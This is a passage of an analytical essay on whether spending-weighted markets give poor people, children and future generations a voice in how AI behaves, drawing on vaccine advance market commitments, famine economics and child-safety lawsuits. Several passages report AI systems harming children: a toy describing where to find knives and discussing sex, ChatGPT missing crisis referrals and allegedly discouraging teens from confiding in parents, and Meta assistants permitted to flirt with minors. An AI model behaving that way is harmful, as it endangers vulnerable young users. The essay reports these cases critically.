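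Some patients had lost hair during treatment with eflornithine, and in 2000 Bristol-Myers Squibb began selling the drug as a cream for women's facial hair. According to *Treatment options for second-stage gambiense human African trypanosomiasis*, a campaign followed, and Aventis, the successor to the original maker, agreed to donate eflornithine and melarsoprol through the WHO. Bristol-Myers Squibb paid for part of the first year's supply. *From Colonial Research Spirit to Global Commitment* reports that recorded cases of sleeping sickness fell by 95% between 2000 and 2018, although better tests and national control programs also contributed.

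Campaigners helped the patients by embarrassing the companies. Neither the patients nor anyone acting for them outbid the cream's customers. The campaign worked because anyone could grasp the scandal in a sentence, which isn't true of most neglected diseases.

Food can also leave a region where people need it because they can't afford it. In *Poverty and Famines* (1981), the economist Amartya Sen argued that people often starve because they have lost the means to get food, even when there is enough of it. In 1973, drought ruined the harvest in the Ethiopian province of Wollo, but food prices there hardly rose, and some food left the province. Farmers who lost their crops also lost their incomes, so they couldn't pay traders to bring food in or keep it there. In Bengal in 1943, wartime spending raised the price of rice much faster than rural laborers' wages. Sen estimated that Bengal had more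 food that year than in 1941, when there was no famine. Other scholars dispute his crop figures for Bengal, but the evidence for his argument doesn't come only from there.

Bengal is the more worrying example for AI. Many laborers went hungry because other people had more to spend, not because their own wages had fallen. Computing power is also scarce, and if businesses bid more for it, a developer that follows revenue has a reason to cut what it gives to people who bring in none.

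### Promising to buy a vaccine in advance

An advance market commitment (AMC) creates demand for a product before the product exists. Kremer, Levin and Snyder (2020), in *Advance Market Commitments*, describe the original idea, which was meant for diseases such as malaria. It works roughly as follows:

1. Donors choose a disease and specify what a vaccine against it must do.
2. They commit themselves to topping up the price of any vaccine that meets the specification.
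3. Companies develop vaccines at their own risk. If nobody succeeds, the donors pay nothing.
4. Poor countries order a successful vaccine and pay a small part of its price, and the donors add the rest.
5. In return for the top-up, the company keeps its price close to the cost of production.

The commitment has to come before the company invests because of what economists call the hold-up problem. Once a company has paid for its research and factories, it gains from selling at any price above the cost of making another dose. Buyers know this and push the price down. A company that expects this won't invest, or will build too small a factory. Kremer, Levin and Snyder (2022), in *Designing Advance Market Commitments for New Vaccines*, model the problem as a negotiation between a supplier and an altruistic donor who bargains for a poor country. They find that a fixed subsidy per dose isn't enough,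 because a company without rivals could build little capacity, sell slowly, and still collect the whole fund. Tying the money to the amount a company commits to produce works better.

In 2007, five countries and the Gates Foundation pledged $1.5 billion to subsidize a pneumococcus vaccine for developing countries. The WHO estimated at the time that the bacterium killed more than 700,000 children under five in those countries each year. Under the final rules, companies competed for ten-year contracts to supply the vaccine at no more than $3.50 a dose. American health authorities were paying $137 a dose in 2019. The donors expected developing countries to need 200 million doses a year. GSK and Pfizer each committed to supply 30 million, which entitled each company to 15% of the fund, or $225 million, as an extra payment on its early doses.

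By 2018, nearly half the children in the 73 eligible countries had received the full course, a higher share than in the rest of the world. Kremer and colleagues report that the vaccines have reached more than 150 million children and saved an estimated 700,000 lives. At the program's initial prices, vaccination cost about $83 for each DALY it prevented.

Some of this would have happened without the AMC, and Kremer and colleagues accept that nobody knows how much. Their best comparison is with the rotavirus vaccine, which Gavi, the alliance that buys vaccines for poor countries, supported over a similar period without an AMC. In Gavi's countries, coverage of the pneumococcal vaccine caught up with the world average almost five years sooner than coverage of the rotavirus vaccine. If the pneumococcal vaccine had spread as slowly, 67 million fewer infants would have received it. One pair of vaccines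 is weak evidence, and *Unjournal Evals*, a set of outside evaluations, calls for robustness checks on the estimates. Kremer and colleagues also helped design the program. Even so, the vaccine is so cheap for the good it does that a small speed-up would have justified the AMC.

Activists objected that $3.50 was more than a dose cost to make. Kremer and colleagues reply that donors had to offer enough for companies to take part, and didn't know how much that was. In one of their calculations, offering $3.50 is better than offering $2 if there is even a 4% risk that the companies would refuse $2. But both companies stayed when the price later fell to $2.90, so Kremer and colleagues concede that at least one would probably have accepted less from the start.

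The pilot is weaker evidence on whether an AMC can bring about an invention. A pneumococcal vaccine for the strains common in rich countries already existed in 2007, and versions for poor countries were in late trials. The money mostly paid for factories and speed. AMCs for products further from completion might do more good, but companies with a nearly finished product have more reason to lobby, and politicians may not want to work for a success that comes after they leave office. Nagar, Cacodcar and Kesselheim (2025) also studied America's COVID-19 vaccine program. In *Advance Market Commitments and Their Role in Public Innovation*, they see strong promise in AMCs but think they need other measures alongside them.

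### Buying AI for people who can't

Donors and governments have started to pay for AI aimed at poor countries, mostly by funding inputs such as computing power. The World Bank argues that small, cheap tools adapted to local conditions could improve medical care, schools, courts and farming advice, and that these countries don't need large models or big data centers. Paul reports in *World Bank launches first digital strategy to expand internet access* that the bank announced a plan in October 2026 for shared computing capacity that countries pay for as they use it, starting in Africa and Latin America. India's government approved about $1.25 billion in 2024 for its IndiaAI Mission, which among other things rents processors to startups and researchers at subsidized rates. Cheap computing makes it easier to build the farming advice in feature B, but startups can also use subsidized processors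 to write software for banks.

Language data is a more targeted purchase. With a $2.2 million grant from the Gates Foundation, the African Next Voices project recorded about 9,000 hours of speech in 18 languages from Kenya, Nigeria and South Africa, including Hausa. The grant was about as much as 9,200 ChatGPT Plus subscribers pay in a year. Developers who would never have paid for Hausa recordings can use them, and the recordings remain available if the grant ends. Buying data suits this problem because a lack of text and speech seems to limit the models' quality more than a lack of customers does.

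Developers can be donors too. In January 2026, OpenAI and the Gates Foundation announced Horizon 1000, which commits $50 million in funding, technology and technical support to bring AI to 1,000 primary health clinics in Africa by 2028, starting in Rwanda. That is about $50,000 per clinic. Its value depends on whether patients get healthier, which didn't clearly happen in the earlier Kenyan trial.

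An AMC for AI could avoid paying for tools that don't work. For example, donors could promise a fixed sum for each farmer who uses a Hausa advice service that passes an independent test. Kremer and colleagues suggest AMCs for agricultural problems in developing countries, though they don't discuss AI. Choosing the target would be harder than it was for vaccines, because general progress in AI also improves performance on tasks that nobody was working on. A donor who had promised in 2023 to reward a model that handles Maltese well would now owe money to companies that probably reached the target while improving their models for everyone else. The donor could set a harder target, but it would have to guess how good ordinary models will be in three years.

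### Pooled buyers who pay for results

In *Full-Stack Alignment*, Edelman, Tan and colleagues (2025) propose a different kind of proxy buyer, a "market intermediary" that uses AI to negotiate for a large group of consumers. It would find out what its members value and sign a contract with a company, such as the maker of an AI assistant. It would then measure how much the assistant had helped members live well by their own standards and pay the company accordingly, so the company would earn nothing extra for keeping people on a screen longer. Edelman and colleagues expect such a buyer to have more bargaining power than separate consumers and to judge benefits that were previously too expensive to measure.

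The intermediary isn't designed for poor people in particular, but pooling would help the farmers who want feature B. It could collect the $6 payments that a $20 subscription would miss and offer the developer $54,000 in a single contract. The email users still bid $60,000, so a donor would need to add slightly more than $6,000 for the farmers to outbid them. The 500 destitute people who want feature C have no money to pool, so a donor would have to pay more than $60,000 to win it for them. That donor would make the whole choice on their behalf, while the farmers' donor would only add to a choice the farmers had already made with their own money.

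Paying for measured benefit also addresses a weakness of user ratings, because an intermediary that waits for the harvest won't pay for advice that only sounded good. But the benefit is hard to measure. Rain affects a harvest more than a chatbot does, so the intermediary needs a comparison group. A company paid for each success will also prefer farmers who were likely to succeed anyway, who are rarely the poorest. Edelman and colleagues call their approach mostly theoretical, and their open questions include how to resist manipulation and who should bear the risk of uncertain results.

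### Who provides the money?

Posner's exception for people whom someone wealthy cares about can also apply when many people on ordinary incomes care about them. If a million people would each give 10 cents to see feature C built, they have $100,000 between them, enough to get C built. But each of them gets the satisfaction of knowing that destitute people have help whether or not they contributed, so each has a reason to let the others pay. Altruistic spending can therefore fall short of what the givers would like. Governments can solve this by collecting the money in taxes.

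Governments also answer to voters, including poor ones, so poor citizens have some control over what their own government buys. That control doesn't always protect them. For example, a Kenyan public authority used an AI model that overcharged poor families for health insurance. Poor people abroad can't vote on a donor country's aid budget.

Donors and governments may not share the priorities of the people they buy for. The Gates Foundation provided 83% of the world's philanthropic funding for neglected-disease research in 2023, according to G-FINDER's *Smart Decisions*, which gives one organization great power over which diseases get attention. Rich countries tend to fund research at home, as Ravelo (2025) describes in *90% of rich countries' global health R&D goes to domestic institutions*. PATH argues in *Health R&D financing in Africa* that countries that pay for their own research keep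 more control over its priorities.

For vaccines, there is a good reply to this. Parents everywhere want their children to survive pneumonia, so a donor is unlikely to misjudge them badly, and a vaccine from a Belgian factory protects a child in Malawi just as well. The reply is weaker for AI, because people disagree about how a chatbot should talk to a teenager or answer a question about religion. Donors can give recipients more say by asking them for part of the price, as the AMC did with countries. Kremer and colleagues consider this an important test for distant products, which might meet a specification without being what people need. But it can also keep people out. India didn't adopt the pneumococcal vaccine until 2017, and then only in a few states. Kremer and colleagues think that lower copayments would have been worthwhile if they had created even a small chance of earlier adoption.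 Besides, the power to refuse belonged to the Indian government, not to the children or their parents. (Giving poor people cash would let them choose for themselves.)

Donor funding can also stop. Research funding for neglected diseases was $4.17 billion in 2023, nearly $650 million below its 2018 peak, according to Impact Global Health's *Smart Decisions* (2025). Devex's *The top grantees of the Gates Foundation in 2025* reports that the foundation's grants fell from $5.4 billion in 2024 to $4.5 billion in 2025. The foundation plans to close by 2045. Ordinary customers can leave too, and a donor with a ten-year contract is committed for longer than a user with a monthly subscription. Donors can also fund things that remain useful after the funding ends, such as a vaccine formula or a Hausa dataset. An AI service needs continued funding because somebody has to pay for every answer, although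 falling prices and models that run on a phone make this less of a problem each year.

The hardest thing to justify is the amount. The $1.5 billion for pneumococcal vaccine didn't come from adding up what poor parents would have paid. Kremer and colleagues' calculations suggest that a donor needn't get the price exactly right, since paying a little too much does far less harm than leaving children without a vaccine. But a donor still needs some standard for how much a child's health is worth, and that standard can itself depend on wealth. The WHO standard they cite treats a health program as highly cost-effective if it averts a DALY for less than the country's annual output per person. The limit is therefore 100 times higher in a country where output per person is $60,000 than in one where it is $600, which is the same ratio that payment weighting gives.

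The rule did no harm in the case of the pneumococcal vaccine, which cost so little per DALY prevented that it would pass in nearly any country. The rule could matter for an AI health service that costs $1,000 per DALY prevented, which would pass easily in a rich country and fail in a very poor one. A donor can instead count a year of healthy life equally everywhere, much as American agencies use one value for every death. The donor can then work out how to divide its budget between a clinic in Rwanda and one in Ohio, but not how large the budget should be.

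## Can parents and schools speak for children?

Children differ from the people donors buy for because their households often have money. A ten-year-old in a family on $60,000 a year isn't poor, but an adult decides how to spend the money. Parents are the most common proxy buyers, and usually better ones than donors, because they know and love the child.

The earlier formula, in which a bid is roughly gain times income, can show how much of the child's interest reaches the market. A parent who buys something that affects them both bids roughly

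y × (own gain + a × the child's gain as the parent sees it),

where y is the parent's income and a is how much the parent cares about the child's welfare compared with their own. If a is 1 and the parent judges the child's gain correctly, the child counts as much as the parent does.

Suppose a talking toy keeps a small girl busy. Her father, who earns $60,000, gains 0.002 in welfare, but she loses 0.003 because she spends less time playing with other children. He cares about her as much as about himself but notices only a third of her loss, so he bids 60,000 × (0.002 − 0.001) = $60. The toy sells even though she loses more than he gains. If he saw the whole loss he would bid nothing, so an honest product test could prevent this sale. It wouldn't prevent a sale to a father who sees the whole loss but gives his daughter's welfare less than two-thirds the weight he gives his own.

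### Does it matter which parent holds the money?

Economists long treated a family as if it pooled its income and had one set of preferences. The economist Pollak explains that in this "unitary model", a couple's spending depends on their total income from sources other than work, not on which of them receives it. If that were true, paying a benefit to the mother instead of the father would change nothing for the child.

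The model is hard to test because families where the mother has more money also differ in other ways. In *Do Husbands and Wives Pool Their Resources?*, Lundberg, Pollak and Wales (1997) used a British reform of the late 1970s. Until then, much of the state's support for children came as a tax allowance, which usually raised the father's take-home pay. The government replaced it with child benefit, a cash payment to the mother, worth about £500 a year to a family with two children by 1980. Lundberg and colleagues looked at clothing in a national survey of household spending because the records separate men's, women's and children's clothing, while rent and food are shared. They found strong evidence that spending on women's and children's clothing rose relative to spending on men's clothing when mothers began receiving the money.

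The reform applied to the whole country, so some other change in those years could have caused part of the shift. But later analysis of individual households' records also found that mothers and children gained while fathers lost, and found no similar shift among married couples without children. Fathers could have offset the reform by cutting what they gave their wives by the same amount, but evidently they didn't offset all of it. More clothes don't prove that the children were better off overall. Pollak himself thinks researchers have given unearned income more attention than its small share of family budgets warrants.

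So a developer who sees one family subscription can't tell whose wishes it reflects. Nobody seems to have tested this for AI, but the findings on cash transfers in Niger are consistent with those on British clothing.

### Children who don't need a buyer

Children usually need an adult to buy them a coat, but they can easily open a free chatbot themselves. The most popular chatbots require users to be at least 13, but 36% of 9-year-olds and 55% of 11-year-olds have used one, according to a survey of 1,211 Americans aged 9 to 17 described in the Youth AI Safety Institute's *Almost half of tweens have used an AI chatbot or companion* (2026). The institute is part of Common Sense Media, a nonprofit that rates media for families.

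In the same survey, 65% had used AI in their free time. An earlier survey of 1,204 children in the same age range found that 86% had used AI, but that figure includes use outside free time (Common Sense Media, 2026). More than four in ten children in the earlier survey said no parent or guardian had ever talked with them about AI safety. The true share may be higher, because the polling firm invited children through parents who were already on its panel (SSRS, *The Common Sense Media Census*, 2026), and such parents are probably more involved than most.

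When a child uses a free chatbot, no adult has to weigh it against other things they could buy. Parents can control its use by giving or refusing permission, but many don't seem to be using that control.

Children's own use of AI is also a doubtful guide to what is good for them. Only 11% of teenage users and 15% of younger ones told the Youth AI Safety Institute that they enjoy AI "a lot", and the gap between use and enjoyment was wider for AI than for any other screen medium in the survey. The institute suggests this may be because children use AI as a tool. But *How Kids and Teen Actually Use AI* (Gallagher, 2026) reports that in the earlier survey, 20% of young users and 42% of daily users would find it hard to stay away from AI. A developer who treats hours of use as evidence of what children want would therefore count time that a child may not have enjoyed much and may have found hard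 to stop.

### Where the buyer and the child can part

Parents and schools may want things from AI that children don't need. The main conflicts concern quiet, surveillance, homework and companionship.

A talking toy gives a tired parent some quiet. Nearly half of American parents of children up to age 8 have bought an AI toy or are considering one, and 43% neither own one nor plan to, according to Common Sense Media's *玩具箱中的人工智能*, a survey republished in China. Parents can't judge such a toy in the shop as they could a coat, because it makes up its sentences and may behave well for a week and badly afterward. In November 2025 the consumer group U.S. PIRG Education Fund published tests of several AI toys. One, a teddy bear called Kumma that ran on an OpenAI model, told testers where to find matches and knives and discussed sex in detail. OpenAI cut off the toy's maker, which withdrew the bear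 and put it back on sale within weeks. The maker reacted to bad publicity before many customers could have discovered the problem.

Surveillance is harder to judge. Parents who link their account to a teenager's can set hours when ChatGPT is unavailable and control features such as voice and image generation, according to TechRepublic's *ChatGPT for Teens Adds New Safeguards*. OpenAI also alerts them in some high-risk situations. An alert might save a child's life, but it might also tell an abusive father that his daughter has been looking for help. Arizona, by contrast, alleges in its complaint against the company that ChatGPT sometimes discourages teenagers from confiding in their parents. A developer can't address both concerns with one rule, and only the parents are likely to cancel a subscription if they dislike the rule it chooses.

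With homework, the adult may understand the child's interest better than the child does. In Common Sense Media's *Teens Who Use AI for Schoolwork Are Handing Off Critical Thinking* (2026), 70% of American teenagers reported using AI for schoolwork, and nearly two-thirds of those used it in ways that handed over the thinking. OpenAI offers a Study mode that asks guiding questions, and parents can turn it on by default at set times. But testers found that a teenager could skip the tutoring by choosing "Show me the answer". A teenager who does this may learn less, and a parent who mainly wants good grades may not object.

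Schools buy for hundreds of children at once, and they have interests of their own, such as preventing cheating in exams. Three-quarters of the children surveyed by SSRS had heard from their school what they may and may not use AI for, but only just over half had learned there how to use it safely. This is consistent with schools putting their own concerns first, although rules are also easier to teach. Schools can do much better. The network that built the tutor Rori for children in Ghana was also a proxy buyer, and it measured whether the children learned.

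### Time with a companion

A child's use of AI and a child's welfare are hardest to tell apart when the AI is a companion. Gault (2026) reports in *Massive New Study Shows How Young People Feel About AI Companions* that Gallup, with Boston Children's Hospital, surveyed more than 16,000 people aged 15 to 22 in 16 countries. A third had used AI as a companion and 68% had asked it for advice. Those who used it as a friend were lonelier, but the researchers couldn't tell whether loneliness leads people to AI friends or AI friends lead to loneliness. About 93% of the whole sample had at least one strong in-person friendship.

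Many of these respondents were adults, so the study is only partly about children. The title of Gallup's *Boston Children's Hospital* page also names Pinterest, so a social media company seems to have had some part in the project. *New youth study points beyond phones in New York's mental health debate* (2026) reports that home safety, household finances and supportive relationships are more strongly linked to wellbeing than online habits are. The company's apparent involvement is relevant to that finding, but the finding is still plausible, and it suggests that changing a chatbot can only partly help an unhappy child.

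NPR's *Nearly 2 out of 3 teens and tweens use AI chatbots* (2026) describes a survey by the JED Foundation, a mental health charity, of 5,500 American students aged 9 to 17. Nearly two-thirds used chatbots both for schoolwork and for company or comfort. Those who turned to AI when distressed had worse mental health and more history of suicidal thoughts, though this doesn't prove that one caused the other. Anne Maheux, a psychologist who wasn't involved, told NPR that preliminary data suggest each may affect the other.

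Tests of the products are more worrying than the surveys. In April 2025, Common Sense Media and Stanford researchers tested the companion apps Character.AI, Nomi and Replika and concluded that nobody under 18 should use them. The Youth AI Safety Institute's *ChatGPT for Teens Risk Assessment* (2026) covers more than 4,000 prompts, some sent before and some after OpenAI launched the teen version of ChatGPT in August 2026. ChatGPT reliably refused explicit sexual roleplay. But after the launch it failed to refer teenagers in crisis to help in more than a quarter of the cases where it should have, and parents received no alert from more than a dozen newly linked test accounts when testers discussed suicide, self-harm or disordered eating.

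OpenAI replied that the testers may have done most of their work before the parental controls were fully active, according to ABC News' *Some guardrails on ChatGPT for Teens don't work as promised* (2026). This could explain the missing alerts. The institute did receive alerts on accounts with weeks of sensitive conversations, and inferred that alerts depend on a long history. But the controls would also have had more time to start working on those accounts. A delay doesn't explain the missed referrals, because ChatGPT doesn't need a linked parent to tell a child where to get help. Common Sense Media takes money from OpenAI, which if anything gives it a reason to soften its criticism.

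### Did purchases change the rules for minors?

If parents were effective proxy buyers, companies would protect children to win or keep parents' money. There is a little evidence of this in Florida's lawsuit, which describes OpenAI advertisements on LinkedIn that assured parents of "always-on teen safety protections", according to PPC Land's *Florida sues OpenAI and Sam Altman over ChatGPT public safety risks*. A company wouldn't pay for such advertisements unless it valued parents' trust. But the order of events suggests that lawsuits, officials and publicity mattered more.

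| Date | Pressure | What OpenAI did |
| --- | --- | --- |
| August 2025 | Parents of Adam Raine, 16, sue over his suicide; 44 attorneys general warn AI companies | |
| September 2025 | Federal Trade Commission opens an inquiry; Senate holds a hearing | Announces teen rules on the day of the hearing; launches parental controls |
| January 2026 | | Begins placing users it judges to be under 18 in a restricted version |
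| June 2026 | Florida sues; other states open a joint investigation | |
| August 2026 | Meta settles child-safety claims for $18 billion | Launches ChatGPT for Teens |
| October 2026 | Eight more states sue | Defends its protections |

The AI Track's *OpenAI Rolls Out New Safety Controls for Teen ChatGPT Users* covers the events of September 2025, and ConsumerAffairs' *States are probing OpenAI’s impact on children and vulnerable users* describes the joint investigation led by New York and California. Timing alone can't prove what caused the rules. OpenAI would have needed months to build a system that guesses ages, so it may have started before the Raine family sued. OpenAI's *Introducing ChatGPT for Teens* (2026) presents the company's protections as the result of research and expert advice. Still, OpenAI announced them on the day of a Senate hearing, which is hard to explain as a coincidence.

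The October suits came after all the rules in the table, so they can't have caused them. Associated Press' *States sue OpenAI, saying it gives life to 'cyberhacking agents'* (2026) notes that all of the states' allegations may concern events before ChatGPT for Teens existed. Scripps News' *OpenAI faces lawsuits from 8 states over ChatGPT's impact on children* (2026) reports that the states want financial penalties and court-ordered safeguards, so the suits could still change what happens next.

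Character.AI, which lets users talk with invented characters, is a clearer case because its new limits drove users away. A Florida mother sued the company in October 2024 over the suicide of her 14-year-old son. The company added a separate model for minors and some parental tools, but more families sued. In October 2025 it announced that it would end open-ended chat for everyone under 18 within a month, citing news reports and questions from regulators among its reasons. The teenagers wanted to keep talking, so a company that followed only its users' demand would have let them. Kentucky sued the company in January 2026, and Bloomberg Government's *Kentucky Lawsuit Offers Blueprint for States to Sue AI Chatbots* describes that complaint as a template for other states.

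In Meta's record, the effects of publicity and law are fairly easy to tell apart. The Louisiana Attorney General's *Attorney General Murrill leads 44 states* summarizes a letter in which attorneys general complained that Meta's internal rules had allowed its AI assistants to flirt with children. Meta removed that passage from its rules in August 2025 after Reuters asked about it, before any court had acted. A year later, according to TechRepublic, a New Mexico court ordered Meta to overhaul its safeguards for teenagers, including those that involve AI chatbots. The cause is clear in that case because the court told the company what to change.

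A company that fears an $18 billion settlement is still following money, as a defender of payment weighting can point out, and that is why such suits work. But a judge, a jury or a legislature decides what a harm to a child should cost the company, so the child's weight comes from a judgment made outside the market, not from what children or their parents would pay.

The law can also strengthen parents' control. Florida wants a court to stop OpenAI from collecting certain data from children under 13 without a parent's consent, according to Bloomberg Law's *Florida Sues OpenAI, Sam Altman Over Chatbot Safety Concerns* (2026). This would protect their privacy, but developers would have even less of children's behavior to learn from.

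### When parents are poor or absent

Even parents who represent their children's interests perfectly can spend only what the family has, so their children get no more influence over AI behavior than the family's money allows. Relying on parents to buy on their children's behalf therefore does very little for the 412 million children in extreme poverty.

Income also affects what parents encourage. Diliberti (2026), in *Higher-Income Parents Use AI More*, surveyed about 1,000 American parents and 1,800 people aged 12 to 18. Richer parents used AI more and encouraged their teenagers to use it more, which could widen the gap in schoolwork. If much of that use replaces thinking, though, poorer teenagers may be missing less than it seems. But lower-income households are more interested in buying AI toys in the future, according to Common Sense Media.

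Some children have no adult who acts for them. Gallup found that young people with no strong friendships, online or in person, were especially likely to lack a trusted adult outside the family, even after controlling for how well they got on with their parents. Such a child may rely on a chatbot more than other children do, and if the parents are absent too, nobody will link an account, set quiet hours or read an alert.

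OpenAI applies its content restrictions to anyone who gives an age from 13 to 17 or whom its system judges to be under 18, whether or not a parent is involved. Children get this consideration without anyone paying for it, which matters most for those whose parents do the least. But the restrictions work only if the system recognizes them as minors. In the institute's tests, accounts registered to adults never switched to the teen version, even when the tester claimed to be 13 and ChatGPT acknowledged it.

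Governments can give poor parents more buying power by paying them cash, as Britain did, and the clothing study suggests that it matters who receives the money. But the amount would still be a political choice, and the money would not help a child whose parent spends it badly.

### Asking children, or giving their parents more votes

Older children can speak for themselves. Under the UN Convention on the Rights of the Child, any child who can form views has the right to express them on matters that affect the child, and adults must give those views weight according to the child's age and maturity. In its guidance on AI and children, first issued in 2020 and revised in 2025, UNICEF applies this to AI and asks governments and companies to involve children in designing and governing it. For an earlier version of the guidance, UNICEF held workshops with about 250 adolescents in five countries.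 In its account of its teen version, OpenAI credits teachers, scientists and other experts, but doesn't mention asking teenagers what the rules should be.

Consultation costs little, and the surveys show that even nine-year-olds can answer sensible questions about AI. But a company chooses which children to ask, what to ask them and whether to act on their answers, so the children have about as much influence as free users who rate AI responses. Consultation also can't include a two-year-old with a talking toy.

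In 1986, the demographer Paul Demeny proposed letting parents vote in elections on behalf of their children until the children were old enough to vote themselves. He was worried about low birth rates and wanted politicians to take more notice of young families. A similar rule could apply to a public vote on how AI should behave toward minors, or to any other AI question that people decide by voting instead of spending.

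Letting parents vote for their children would greatly change the weights. Suppose one couple lives on $60,000 and has one child, while another lives on $600 and has four. If every member of both families stood to gain equally from some change, weighting by purchases would give each person in the richer family 100 times the weight of each person in the poorer one. With one vote per person and parents casting their children's votes, the richer family would have three votes and the poorer family six. About 29% of votes worldwide would belong to people under 18, with a larger share in poor countries, where populations are younger.

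Letting parents vote for their children removes the effect of income but leaves the other half of the formula unchanged. The father who bought the talking toy would have an extra vote for talking toys. A Common Sense Media (2026) survey of parents and of children aged 12 to 17 found the children more optimistic about AI in general, although both groups wanted safeguards. A parent voting on behalf of a 15-year-old may therefore vote against the teenager's wishes, rightly or wrongly.

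Letting teenagers cast their own votes from 14 or 16 would deal with much of this, and parents would then vote only for children too young to have an opinion. A child in an orphanage would need a guardian to vote for them, and the state would have to choose that guardian. People not yet born may not even have a parent to vote for them.

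## Can today's markets speak for people not yet born?

Nobody can buy anything before they are born, but some people alive now make money by guessing what later people will want. Suppose a 70-year-old owns a wood of young oaks that will be ready to fell in 80 years. She won't see the harvest, but a 40-year-old may buy the growing trees from her and sell them to somebody younger 30 years later. Each buyer will pay more if they expect the next buyer to pay more. So if people in 2106 will want oak, the owner has a reason to keep deer away from the saplings in 2026, even if she doesn't care about anyone in 2106.

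The economist Harold Hotelling made a similar argument about mines in 1931. A mine owner can sell the ore now and invest the money, or leave it in the ground and sell it later. Waiting pays better if the ore's value, after the cost of extraction, is rising faster than the interest rate. An owner who foresees a shortage expects high prices, so she holds ore back for the people who will need it most. Hotelling even worried that owners with few competitors would hold back too much. Wolf (1996), in *Markets, Justice, and the Interests of Future Generations*, points out that if this is right, conservationists are mostly helping mine owners keep prices high.

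Two more arguments support relying on markets, and neither requires an official to decide what people in 2106 deserve. First, a shortage rewards anyone who finds a substitute, as the economist Julian Simon stressed. People want copper for what it does, such as carrying phone calls, and fiber-optic cable can do that too. Second, parents leave houses, farms and savings to their children.

### Where the chain breaks

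Owners of a resource save less of it for future people when they expect those people to be poorer, because the reason to wait is the price those people will be able to pay. Suppose a ton of ore would bring a profit of $100 now, and the interest rate is 3%. In 50 years, $100 in the bank grows to $438, so the owner will wait that long only if she expects at least $438 for the ore. If people then are as rich as people now and need the ore badly, they might pay $500, and she waits. If they need it just as badly but are half as rich, they will bid about $250, because a bid is roughly the bidder's gain times their income, and she digs the ore up now.

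Wolf criticizes Hotelling for expecting resources to run down while assuming that buyers would still have the money to pay rising prices. If owners expect the whole economy to decline, they have a reason to sell everything before prices fall. Norgaard (1991), in *Sustainability as Intergenerational Equity*, reports that attempts to explain the history of mineral prices with Hotelling's rule have failed.

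Interest causes problems for later people even if they are rich. A formula from 1849 that foresters still use implies that an owner who wants the most valuable stream of income should cut down a forest and not replant it if its value grows more slowly than money in the bank. Norgaard notes that the value of tropical rainforests typically grows this slowly. These forests may need a century to regain most of their natural diversity after a harvest.

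Wolf also objects that owners die, and that company managers often need quick results to keep their jobs. Death is less of a problem than he suggests, because the 70-year-old can sell her oaks. His point about managers is stronger. The chain also doesn't work at all for things nobody owns, such as the climate of 2106. No one can sell it, so no one loses resale value by damaging it.

Bequests don't depend on resale, but parents care less about distant descendants than about their children. If overusing a resource would benefit the next three generations and hurt the sixth, a loving parent has a reason to overuse it. Suppose each generation gives its children's welfare half the weight of its own, and cares about later descendants only through those children. A descendant eight generations away, around 200 years from now, gets 1/256 of the weight the giver places on their own welfare. That descendant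 also has up to 256 ancestors in the giver's generation, so even a devoted ancestor provides only a small part of what the descendant inherits, and may be tempted to let the others provide it all.

Norgaard uses a simulated economy with a forest, produced capital and labor, and invented numbers, to show how much future consumption depends on parents' concern for the young. If the old give the welfare of the young half the weight of their own, total consumption falls by 80% within 16 periods. At three-quarters of the weight, it stays about level. At equal weight, it grows sixfold, although the people at the start consume less than a third of what their more selfish counterparts do. All three outcomes are efficient, meaning that nobody could do better without somebody else doing worse, so a test of efficiency alone would not rule out the collapse in consumption.

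### Trades that nobody can make

Economists say a market is missing when a trade would benefit both sides but can't take place. Paul Samuelson described the best-known example in 1958, which Lee (2019) explains in *Samuelson's Contributions to Population Theory and Overlapping Generations in Economics*. In his example, people work for two periods of their lives and retire for the third, and they can't store food for old age because nothing they produce keeps. Older workers can lend to younger ones and collect when they retire, but they have to accept an interest rate of about minus 2% a year, so people eat well when young and badly when old.

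Everyone could do better if each generation of workers fed the retired and could count on being fed by the next generation in turn. Samuelson called a guarantee of that later support a "draft on the yet-unborn". A market can't supply it, because some of the people who must honor the promise haven't been born and can't agree to it.

This inefficiency doesn't prove that markets neglect future people. In *Overlapping Generations*, Shell describes his 1971 finding that it arises solely because time has no end in the model. Samuelson's scheme helps everyone because each generation that feeds its elders is later fed by the next. A last generation would feed its elders and get nothing back. The missing trade would also move food from later people to earlier ones, so it would not protect the unborn from the living.

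Insurance is a better example of what the unborn lose. Suppose each generation's savings typically gain or lose $12,000 per person, depending on whether it retires in a boom or a crash. If each generation passes half its gain or loss to the next, it bears half its own result and half the previous generation's. The two partly cancel out on average, so the typical swing falls to about $8,500. If 16 generations share each result equally, it falls to $3,000. *Intergenerational Risk Sharing* (Gordon and Varian, 1985) shows that in the simplest case the risk shrinks toward zero as more generations join.

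Insurance works only if people sign up before they know the outcome, and the unborn can't. Gordon and Varian consider whether an agent could sign for them. But no court could make people accept losses that an agent had agreed to before their birth, so the agent couldn't collect from those who lost under the contract and would have no reason to pay those who gained. A government can do better because it can tax people who never signed. It can borrow during a war or recession and let later generations repay part of the debt. Gordon and Varian suggest that early Social Security payments worked in much this way, helping Americans who had lost savings and wages in the Depression.

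Sharing has limits, because a loss that one generation passes on grows with interest. If savings double over a generation, Gordon and Varian's formula has each generation pass on only a quarter of its risk. Later generations may also repeal the scheme. A generation born after a crash might reasonably object that it never agreed to pay for earlier losses. If the test is whether each generation gains, given what it knows at birth, the market outcome is already efficient. Gordon and Varian instead judge the scheme by what each generation could expect when the scheme began. Ball and Mankiw similarly compare real economies with the bargain that generations would make before they knew their place in history. How much the unborn lose by being absent from today's markets therefore depends on whether we imagine asking them before or after they know their luck.

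### The division comes first

Even if markets could handle all these trades, they wouldn't determine how much future people should own to begin with. Howarth and Norgaard (1990), in *Intergenerational resource rights, efficiency, and social optimality*, complain that economists often call a way of using up a resource "optimal" when they have shown only that it is efficient. A small model in Norgaard's 1991 paper shows the difference, using two overlapping generations that share a resource that runs out over three periods. The model allows different transfers of income from the first generation to the second, then leaves the allocation to a competitive market.

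| Transfer to the second generation | Welfare of the first | Welfare of the second | Resource used in the last period |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 1.73 | 0.19 | 0.12 |
| 1.5 | 1.10 | 1.13 | 0.53 |
| 3 | 0.46 | 2.00 | 0.75 |

All three rows are efficient, but the resource's price nearly triples over the three periods with no transfer and roughly doubles with a transfer of 1.5. A market can produce any of these outcomes, and the transfer, which is made before trading starts, determines which one. The living hold everything at the start, so if they transfer nothing, the second generation gets the outcome in the first row.

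People also argue about fair shares among the living, but a poor person today can earn, vote, strike or steal. The second generation in the first row can do none of these before the first generation has used up most of the resource.

### What is a benefit in 200 years worth today?

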